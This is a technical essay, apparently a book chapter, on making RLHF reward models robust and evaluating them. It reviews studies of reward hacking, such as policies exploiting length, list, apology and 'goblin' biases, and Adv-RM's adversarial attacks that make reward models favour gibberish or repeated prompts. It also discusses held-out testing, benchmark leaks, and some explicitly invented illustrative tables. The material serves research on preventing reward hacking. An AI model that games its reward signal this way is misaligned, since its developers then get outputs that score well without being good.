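Counting features in the data won't reveal every shortcut. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. List format therefore barely predicted the label overall. Yet when they trained policies against five of these reward models, three of the policies wrote lists about half the time. Equal overall rates can hide a preference that holds only in some contexts, and they don't determine how a reward model scores responses unlike any in its data.

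Once a developer has identified a shortcut, a language model can write pairs in which the shortcut favours the worse answer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) does this for a test called PreferenceHack. GPT-4o-mini rewrites wrong answers to make them longer, list-formatted or more positive in tone, and the reward model has to prefer the correct answer. Such pairs need no new preference labels as long as the edits leave the errors in place. The paper also corrects biases without retraining, using up to 130 examples to adjust a model's internal activations. This method outperformed GPT-4o on PreferenceHack.

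### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, short for "robust reward model", is an earlier method that doesn't require the developer to identify the shortcut. Its causal argument divides the influences on a label into two parts. The contextual signal S is how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. The artefact A covers differences that would be the same under any prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening. Suppose the log-odds of the label are

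β₁S + β₂A

If the artefact A is always proportional to the contextual signal S, so that A = kS, then any weights β₁ on the signal and β₂ on the artefact that give the same value of β₁ + kβ₂ fit the data equally well. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the artefact matters. Moving the two responses to an unrelated prompt separates the two influences, because it removes the contextual signal and leaves the artefact unchanged.

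For each prompt, the method borrows the responses to two other random prompts. With the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight compare one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response wins.
- Six compare two borrowed responses, and the label is a tie.

The eight pairs have no length bias on average. A preferred response is often longer than a borrowed rejected one, but a rejected response is shorter than a borrowed preferred one just as often, so the two effects cancel. If the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs, it wins only (0.8 + 4)/9, or 53%, of the nine pairs that have a winner.

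Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled half of them at random and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that artefacts matter less in maths and code. The artefacts may also have helped the ordinary model guess correctly, as length does in the example above.

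They also trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by different reward models. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that trains a reward model to separate quality from length. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
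| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

This is good evidence that RRM reduces the length shortcut, but weaker evidence that it removes others. ODIN, which targets only length, achieved most of RRM's gain in length-adjusted win rate and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. The ties added very little.

The method also has a loophole, because every new pair contains at least one off-topic response. A reward model could fit all these pairs by scoring relevance first and adding a length bonus only for relevant responses. Liu and colleagues prove that their pairs remove the effect of artefacts, but the proof assumes that this effect doesn't depend on the prompt. The shorter responses suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for length in practice.

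### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that adds preference pairs to the training data, including on-topic ones. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of these respects while changing as little else as possible. For example, if a correct answer says to boil an egg for eight minutes, the worse version might say 40.

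Such a rewrite can still teach a shortcut, because making an answer more complete usually makes it longer. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. For a score gap of Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

If raters prefer the longer response in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half, the average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward model scores both responses equally. If the responses in each pair differ only in length and the model scores the longer one 1.39 points higher, the average loss is 0.92, so training reduces this bonus for length.

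With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses directly, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of its lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. Some of the gain seems to depend on which model writes the extra pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

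Crome also did better on reWordBench, which alters existing test items, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. But its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so much of the sensitivity to superficial changes remained.

The researchers also used both reward models to select responses with best-of-N, and had GPT-4 compare the selections. Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. They regard its steady gains as evidence of robustness to rare shortcuts, which become easier to find as N increases. But Crome won about twice as often as it lost at every N, and the gap between its win and loss rates widened because there were fewer ties. The test also puts little optimization pressure on the reward models, since best-of-32 moves at most 2.5 nats from the starting model.

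Every version with ties did better than rewrites alone. Ties on unrelated prompts gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content and labelling the two as tied worked better. A developer can combine both kinds of tie, but Crome still relies on a language model to decide which qualities matter. If that model rates extra detail as a virtue for every prompt, the rewrites could reinforce the preference for longer answers.

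### Finding shortcuts before the policy does

Policy training often exposes shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which raised its score, and training collapsed. This single example doesn't show how common such failures are.

The same researchers sorted by hand responses from policy training into hacked and normal ones, then compared a language model's internal representations of them. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. So a developer who finds a few hacked responses might be able to search for others automatically and use them as the rejected responses in new preference pairs.

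A shortcut can also spread beyond the prompts where training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The reward signal meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured responses with these words. In an audit comparing responses to the same problems, it scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of datasets.

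The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Although the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data it used for later training by imitation. It removed the reward signal and filtered the data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the signal came from a model trained on preference pairs, so this case is evidence about rewards in general, not about the diversity of preference data. It is still a good reason to fix shortcuts that affect only rare prompts.

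Adv-RM, from Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately searches for such failures. It trains a separate policy, the adversary, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The adversary's reward is

R₁ − kR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the second model. T is the first model's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt. The researchers set k between 8 and 12, which strongly rewards a low score from the second model. The constant C is large enough that failing to exceed T is always worse than exceeding it.

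Attacks on three leading reward models exposed a different weakness in each. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked, respectively. Ordinary language models rarely write such responses, so sampling from more model families would be an inefficient way to find these flaws.

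Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labelling the ordinary response as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. The attack no longer worked after two rounds.

The repaired model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, barely above the original's 83.3%, but policies trained against it kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. In a simulation with a gold reward model, policies' peak reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the reward didn't collapse afterwards. A developer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

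Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. Even targeted data therefore needs variety. The method requires no human labels, but it uses about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF (672 GPU-hours instead of 224 in these experiments). It also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly.

### Errors that reward models share

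Another common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. They then trained five reward models from each language model on the same preference data. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, but they differed under optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

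Combining reward models into an ensemble reduced their individual errors. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. With an ensemble of five models from the same pretraining run, the figure was 87.3%, and with five from different pretraining runs it was 90%.

Even the more diverse ensemble kept the shortcuts its members shared. The share of outputs formatted as lists rose to about half with the ensemble, as it had with three of its members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. The five models had learned from the same labels, so they made similar mistakes on text far from the training data.

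Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy's performance approaches what it would achieve with the ideal reward if the models' errors are unbiased. They also showed that an error shared by all the models remains. Suppose five models all overrate lists by half a point and also make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45, but leaves the half-point error unchanged. At a KL penalty of λ = 0.25, that error multiplies a list's odds by e², or about 7, however many models the developer adds.

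Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the members agree about the shortcut. Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversary's. Disagreement is more useful for finding bad responses to add to the training data than for adjusting every score.

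### When to buy breadth, targeted pairs or a new objective

A developer can choose between these remedies by editing responses and measuring how the scores change. To test for a length shortcut, they could pad 50 responses for each intent without adding information, then score both versions. If padding raises scores for nearly every intent, more pairs of the usual kind won't help, and contrary pairs are the better choice. If it raises scores only for a few intents with little data, those intents probably need broader coverage. Broader coverage is also the right choice when the reward model makes many unrelated mistakes on unfamiliar requests.

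Targeted pairs take little work to produce because a language model can write them, but people should check a sample. A rewrite meant to add padding may also add useful information, which would make its label wrong. When nobody knows what the shortcut is, RRM is the simplest method to try because it only rearranges existing responses. Adv-RM is worth the extra computing when the policy will be trained for a long time and its developer has a second reward model that makes different mistakes.

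Changing the training objective is a sensible first step when labels are scarce. ODIN does this for length alone. Hong and colleagues took a more general approach, adding a penalty on average scores to the Bradley–Terry loss. In their largest experiment, with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's responses 40% shorter while raising its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7%. But the penalty doesn't specify which features deserve a high score. If longer responses win 80% of the training pairs, the data still favour length, so the developer may also need pairs in which the shorter response wins.

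Too many contrary pairs would reverse the bias, as happens with model identity when too many pairs are reversed. A policy could then raise its score by leaving out useful detail. The developer should repeat the padding test after each batch and stop when padding no longer raises the score.

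## Testing on unseen requests and unseen models

A developer who already suspects a shortcut can confirm it by padding responses and comparing their scores. To learn how well a finished reward model scores unfamiliar material in general, the developer needs test pairs unlike the training pairs, which a random held-out sample can't provide.

### Holding out whole groups

Before training, the developer should set aside every prompt for a few intents, every response from at least one model family, and every pair from the latest policy checkpoints. A family should include the models that other developers built from it. Holding out Llama's responses achieves little if Tulu 3's responses stay in the training data, because Tulu 3 is Llama 3.1 with further training.

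Testing combinations of familiar and new prompts and response models, as Hong and colleagues did, makes a low score easier to interpret. The dataset probably needs more kinds of prompt if accuracy falls on new intents with familiar response models, and more kinds of response if it falls only on responses from a new model family.

Holding out groups leaves less data for training. To avoid this, a developer can train several trial reward models, each without one group, test each on the group it missed, and then train the final one on all the data. This procedure tests the dataset and training method rather than the final model, but it estimates how well that model will handle the next unfamiliar intent. It doesn't suit checkpoints, because a reward model in use always scores responses from later checkpoints than those it trained on.

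The next table shows invented accuracies for two reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs. The narrow dataset is mostly programming questions answered by one model family, while the broad one covers 15 intents and five families. Neither dataset includes travel plans, poems or SQL queries. Each test group has 400 pairs.

| Test group | Narrow dataset | Broad dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out pairs from its own dataset | 76% | 77% |
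| Travel plans | 64% | 71% |
| Poems | 61% | 69% |
| SQL queries | 72% | 58% |
| New model family | 66% | 73% |
| Later checkpoint | 62% | 68% |
| Average of the five unseen groups | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| Worst unseen group | 61% | 58% |

The reward model trained on the broad dataset has the better average, but it is not much better than chance on SQL, perhaps because it saw few programming questions of any kind. A policy trained on SQL requests could exploit that weakness regardless of the average. The developer should probably keep the broad dataset and add SQL pairs, or use a program to check the queries instead. If they add SQL pairs, they would need to hold out another intent, because SQL would no longer be unseen.

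### How many pairs a group needs

With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. Testing both reward models on the same pairs helps, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models disagree on a fraction d of n pairs and their accuracies differ by g, the standard error of the difference is

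√((d − g²)/n)

| Test design, with accuracy near 75% | Pairs for a three-point gap to equal its 95% margin of error | Pairs to detect a true three-point gap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Different pairs for each reward model | 1,600 each | 3,300 each |
| Same pairs, models disagree on 30% | 1,280 | 2,600 |
| Same pairs, models disagree on 15% | 640 | 1,300 |

A few hundred pairs per group are therefore enough to catch a serious failure, like the 14-point gap on SQL, but not to choose between two good datasets. Careful labelling also matters, because if 15% of the test labels are wrong, a true three-point gap shrinks to 2.1 points and takes about twice as many pairs to detect.

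The lowest-scoring group also tends to score below its true accuracy. If 20 groups each had a true accuracy of 75% and were tested on 100 pairs each, the lowest score would average about 67% by chance. The developer should retest that group on fresh pairs before spending money to fix it.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. The researchers took an existing reward model and Stiennon and colleagues' English summarisation pairs, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy.

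| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the prompts did. It also made the reward model's confidence less reliable, which is dangerous in policy training because a confident mistake gives the worse response a much higher score. But machine translation may have obscured the differences between the summaries being compared, so the original labels may fit the translations less well.

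The researchers also replaced words in the prompts at random. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This doesn't necessarily show robustness, because a reward model that ignores the prompt would lose no accuracy when the prompt changes.

One method for detecting unfamiliar pairs uses only the reward model's scores, without labels. Given a pair with translated responses and an ordinary pair, it identified the translated one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method relies on the absolute size of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined, so it can't replace a labelled test.

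Tests on unfamiliar data can reveal differences between reward models that ordinary held-out pairs do not. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones from DPO. The ordinary models won 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset and 95% on pairs from other datasets. They also produced better policies when the researchers used them to label new responses.

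A new subject isn't always a hard test, though. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes 69 tests with unfamiliar data, and reward models did remarkably well on the most extreme ones, partly because they preferred text to which a language model assigns high probability. This shortcut works for many subjects, but the reward models often failed when the prompt offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly. Held-out intents should therefore include some pairs in which an obvious shortcut favours the wrong response.

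### One subject, four styles

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models change their rankings when the request changes. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, written by language models from a pool of seven. Each style has one of five levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two of an item's four styles differ by at least eight levels in total, out of a possible 20.

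A language model then read all four responses and wrote four prompts, each making a different response the best choice. In one item, about armed robbery, a terse and formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording the request changes the ranking.

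The table compares some of the 24 tested models with an imaginary one that always ranks the four responses in the same order, whatever the prompt.

| Model | Correct pairs | Correct choice from four | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Two models trained with DPO | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |
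| Imaginary model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The two DPO models are closest to the imaginary one in accuracy, yet they are about as consistent as the Skywork model. High consistency alone therefore doesn't make a reward model good, because it can come from preferring one style regardless of the request. Skywork's results also fit a strong preference for particular styles. A reward model that ignored the prompt 68% of the time and was always right otherwise would get 66% of pairs and 49% of four-way choices correct. Random mistakes could produce similar figures, so the scores alone don't show how often Skywork ignores the prompt.

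Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand, but prompts written by a language model may not always make one style clearly better. Zhou and Li also didn't test whether reward models with higher scores train better policies.

Their test method could also be adapted for training data. If a dataset contains the same two responses under two prompts, with opposite labels, a reward model that ignores the prompts cannot predict both labels. A broad dataset without such examples could still train a reward model to favour one house style for every request.

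### What RewardBench 2 measures

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has become a standard test of general accuracy. It uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Twenty language models supplied most of the responses. In five of the six subsets, each item has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on an ordinary pair. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

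The subsets cover factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus and ties. For precise instructions, a program checks whether a response obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u. All four responses to an item come from the same model, so recognising which model wrote a response doesn't help. In the focus subset, the bad responses answer a slightly different question. Questions in the ties subset, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. This subset tests whether the reward model scores all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one.

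Choosing from four responses leaves less room for lucky guesses than choosing between two. Lucky guesses are a particular problem with generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 30% of these models' correct choices between two responses came with a flawed critique.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two public preference mixtures, separately and together. The table shows their best results with the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 as the base.

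| Training data | Pairs | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 270,000 | 63.5 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Skywork mixture | 80,000 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 350,000 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

Combining the mixtures gave the best average with every base model tested with all three options. With Tulu 3, though, the combination improved the average but lowered the focus score by nearly five points compared with Skywork data alone. The combined dataset is also larger, so the gain in the average isn't necessarily due to its variety.

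The average gives each subset equal weight, so each of the 102 items in the ties subset counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 in the focus subset. The precise-instructions subset has only 160 items, so a score of 40% on it has a margin of error of nearly eight points. Fudan NLP Lab's *RMB* has a finer breakdown, covering 49 kinds of request, with responses from 14 models. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists *RMB* at 25,845 items, or roughly 530 per kind of request.

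Adding benchmarks provides less new evidence than it seems to. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results on eight, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, but RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts. Malik and colleagues also found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and other tests across 17 reward models.

### Leaks between training and test

A reward model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. Benchmarks are on the public web, and Lambert points out that people paste benchmark questions into chatbots whose logs can later become training data.

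*Skywork-Reward* (2024) shows how easily benchmark prompts leak into training data. The maintainers of RewardBench told the Skywork team that about 5,000 prompts in its 80,000-pair dataset might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from a synthetic dataset, so the copying may not have been deliberate. In another public collection, Preference 700K, a search for shared runs of words flagged 15,349 prompts, which matched 800 of RewardBench's roughly 3,000 prompts. That overlap is too large to ignore, though some matches may only be common phrases.

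*BAITBENCH* (2026) lists ways test data can leak that a search for matching words can miss. Training and test items can come from the same source, or a developer can consult the same test set so often that their choices begin to fit its quirks. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its method on 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 subsets and tests it on the rest. The test items are separate from the development items but of the same kind. A developer should keep at least one held-out group for a single final test.

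Even if the preference data is clean, a benchmark isn't unseen if the base model saw it during pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model gets 850 of 1,000 items right, including 95 of 100 leaked ones, its adjusted score is 75.5%. That is a lower bound, because the model might have answered some of those 95 correctly without the leak. Leaving out the leaked items gives 755 of 900, or 83.9%. Now that RewardBench 2 is public, its once-unseen prompts can leak in the same way.

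A test with new prompts can still use responses from the same models as the training data. RewardBench 2's responses come from popular models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Tulu 3 and GPT-4o, which many preference datasets also use. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The best model family to hold out is therefore one that is absent from the training pairs and doesn't include the reward model's base model.

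### How well accuracy predicts policy results

Even a clean test of accuracy may be a poor guide to the policy that a reward model will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs, with a different share of labels reversed for each. They used each in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible gain in gold reward the resulting policy achieved.

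The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. (It would be 1 if ranking by accuracy always put the policies in the right order, and 0 if accuracy were no guide.) Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. In another best-of-N test, the correlation was much lower among reward models that differed in the amount of training data than among those that differed in their base model. The researchers suggest that this was because the models trained on different amounts of data had such similar accuracies. Even so, accuracy may be an unreliable way to choose between datasets.

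A simple model helps explain the problem. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues' equations then imply that a reward model with pairwise accuracy a delivers the following share of any rise in proxy reward as a rise in gold reward:

sin²(π(a − ½))

The share is 35% at 70% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 65% at 80%. Under these assumptions, gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises, so the harmful kind of overoptimisation can't happen. In the experiments, gold reward hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly all proxies with another, even at similar accuracies. So real errors aren't just independent noise, and accuracy doesn't measure how many of them are among the responses the policy will find.

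Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. It also made the result depend less on which responses were in the test. For the same total number of responses, using more per prompt generally helped more than using more prompts. But for the same number of noisy human comparisons, using more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage under reinforcement learning.

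Accuracy on one kind of prompt also predicted results under best-of-N better than under reinforcement learning. Accuracy on maths correlated with policy results on maths at 0.61 under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under reinforcement learning. A low score on one kind of prompt is still a reason to investigate, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well on those prompts.

Accuracy on newer benchmarks predicts best-of-N results much better than accuracy on older ones. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and the models' results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. They used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got too many right for the reward model's pick to matter.

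Reinforcement learning remained harder to predict. They trained the same Tulu 3 policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, against 17 of the reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 base, data including the Tulu mixture | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
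| Tulu 3 base, Skywork mixture only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but score differences of up to 19 points among the nine good ones made no clear difference to the policy. The three with the highest scores also did best at best-of-16 sampling, yet their policies barely improved on the starting model. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and policy should share a lineage. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model, so the problem arose even between two branches of one family. Only three reward models support this finding, all with the same base, though the gap persisted when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

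Results from the two reward models trained only on Skywork data suggest that coverage matters more than benchmark accuracy. These models scored higher on the benchmark than most of the nine good ones, but the policies trained with them did worse, probably because the policies' prompts came from the Tulu mixture. That mixture also included responses from the starting policy and had over three times as many pairs, so the prompts may not be the only reason. The results don't show whether any of these datasets prevented reward hacking, because the researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint, which would hide a later collapse.

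Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, chose their benchmark's measures by checking them against human opinions of trained policies. According to LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, nine reward models each picked preferred responses from 16 per prompt, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained with DPO on each model's choices, and people cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies. This is closer to real use than a test of accuracy, but the reward models did not have to score the trained policies' responses. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, still found only a weak correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of optimised policies.

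Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's starting model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

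## Training a policy against the reward model

To determine whether broader data makes a reward model harder to exploit, a developer has to train policies against two reward models that differ only in the breadth of their data, and keep training until at least one of the policies gets worse. Benchmark scores are not enough to determine this.

### A controlled comparison

The comparison starts with two preference datasets of the same size, say 10,000 pairs each. The narrow one might cover three intents with responses from one model family, and the broad one might cover 15 intents with responses from five families. The same people or gold reward model should label both, and each prompt should have only one pair, so that neither labelling standards nor repeated prompts can explain the result.

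The developer trains a reward model on each dataset, using the same base model and settings, then rescales the scores so that both models' scores have the same spread on a shared set of responses. Without rescaling, a policy trained against the model with the wider spread would move further from its starting point under the same KL penalty.

The same starting policy then trains against each reward model on the same prompts. The comparison is worth running twice, once with prompts from the three intents that both datasets cover and once with prompts from all 15, because the narrow dataset could easily lead to the better policy in the first run and the worse one in the second.

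Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute of the ways to apply increasing optimisation pressure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts and raises N from 1 to 405, which the usual formula puts at a KL divergence of about 5 nats from the initial policy. It compares three training methods, not datasets, and the responses chosen by the ordinary Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. Even N = 1,000,000 reaches only 12.8 nats, so the developer also needs to run reinforcement learning and save checkpoints throughout.

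An independent judge should score the checkpoints. The *Rufus-Air* recipe evaluates its policy every five steps on held-out prompts, but it scores the responses with the same reward model used to train the policy. This can detect overfitting to the training prompts but not reward hacking, because hacked responses to new prompts would also score highly. A model from a different family, trained on neither dataset, would be a better judge, and people should check a sample of its judgements.

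The choice of judge also affects where the peak appears. Ivison and colleagues trained their best policy for three passes over its prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, kept rising, but its maths score peaked after one pass and its score on instructions that a program can check after half a pass.

For each reward model, the developer records the peak gold reward, the KL divergence at the peak, and how far gold reward has fallen by some fixed later point. Picking the highest of many noisy checkpoints overstates both the peak and the fall, so smoothing the curve first is better. Each comparison also needs several random seeds, ideally with a fresh sample of pairs for each seed.

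### Higher accuracy, earlier peak

The next table gives invented results for two reward models. The gold rewards follow Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.35 for the narrow dataset and α = 1.3 and β = 0.6 for the broad one.

| | Narrow dataset | Broad dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen groups | 70% | 74% |
| Gold reward at 5 nats | 1.38 | 1.83 |
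| Peak gold reward | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | 23 | 10 |
| Gold reward at 50 nats | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Gold reward at 100 nats | 0.94 | −0.82 |
| Fall from the peak by 100 nats | 0.74 | 2.74 |

The reward model trained on the broad dataset ranks ordinary responses better, so the policy improves faster at first. But this reward model also has a worse flaw, which affects responses unlike those it was trained on. Perhaps the dataset's responses all came from older models, and none resembled the long, confident answers that the policy eventually writes.

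Which dataset is better depends on when training stops, because the curves cross at about 24 nats. A developer who tracks gold reward and stops near 10 nats gets a better policy from the broad dataset, while one who always trains to 50 nats does better with the narrow one. "Less reward hacking" could reasonably describe either the higher peak or the smaller fall, so researchers should report both.

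The peak's location is the hardest of the three results to measure. Between 7 and 15 nats, the broad dataset's gold reward stays within 0.04 of its peak. If gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, an average over 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of 0.03, so the highest-scoring checkpoint could fall almost anywhere in that range by chance.

### Six sources against one

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested whether a broader preference dataset produces a better policy. They trained some reward models on UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs and others on a mixture of 259,851 pairs from six sources. The mixture had 60,908 pairs each from UltraFeedback, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar (a dataset of AI-ranked responses), plus 9,270 from HelpSteer and 6,949 from PRM800K, a set of maths solutions. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against each reward model using only UltraFeedback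 prompts.

| | UltraFeedback, 13B | Mixture, 13B | UltraFeedback, 70B | Mixture, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 61.0 | 79.8 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Best-of-16 average | 56.9 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Trained policy, average | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Trained policy, maths | 53.0 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| Trained policy, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 31.6 |

With the smaller reward model, the mixture added 18.8 points on RewardBench and 1.4 points in best-of-16 sampling, but the policy trained with reinforcement learning was no better on average. With the larger reward model, the mixture hardly changed the benchmark score and made the policy worse at maths.

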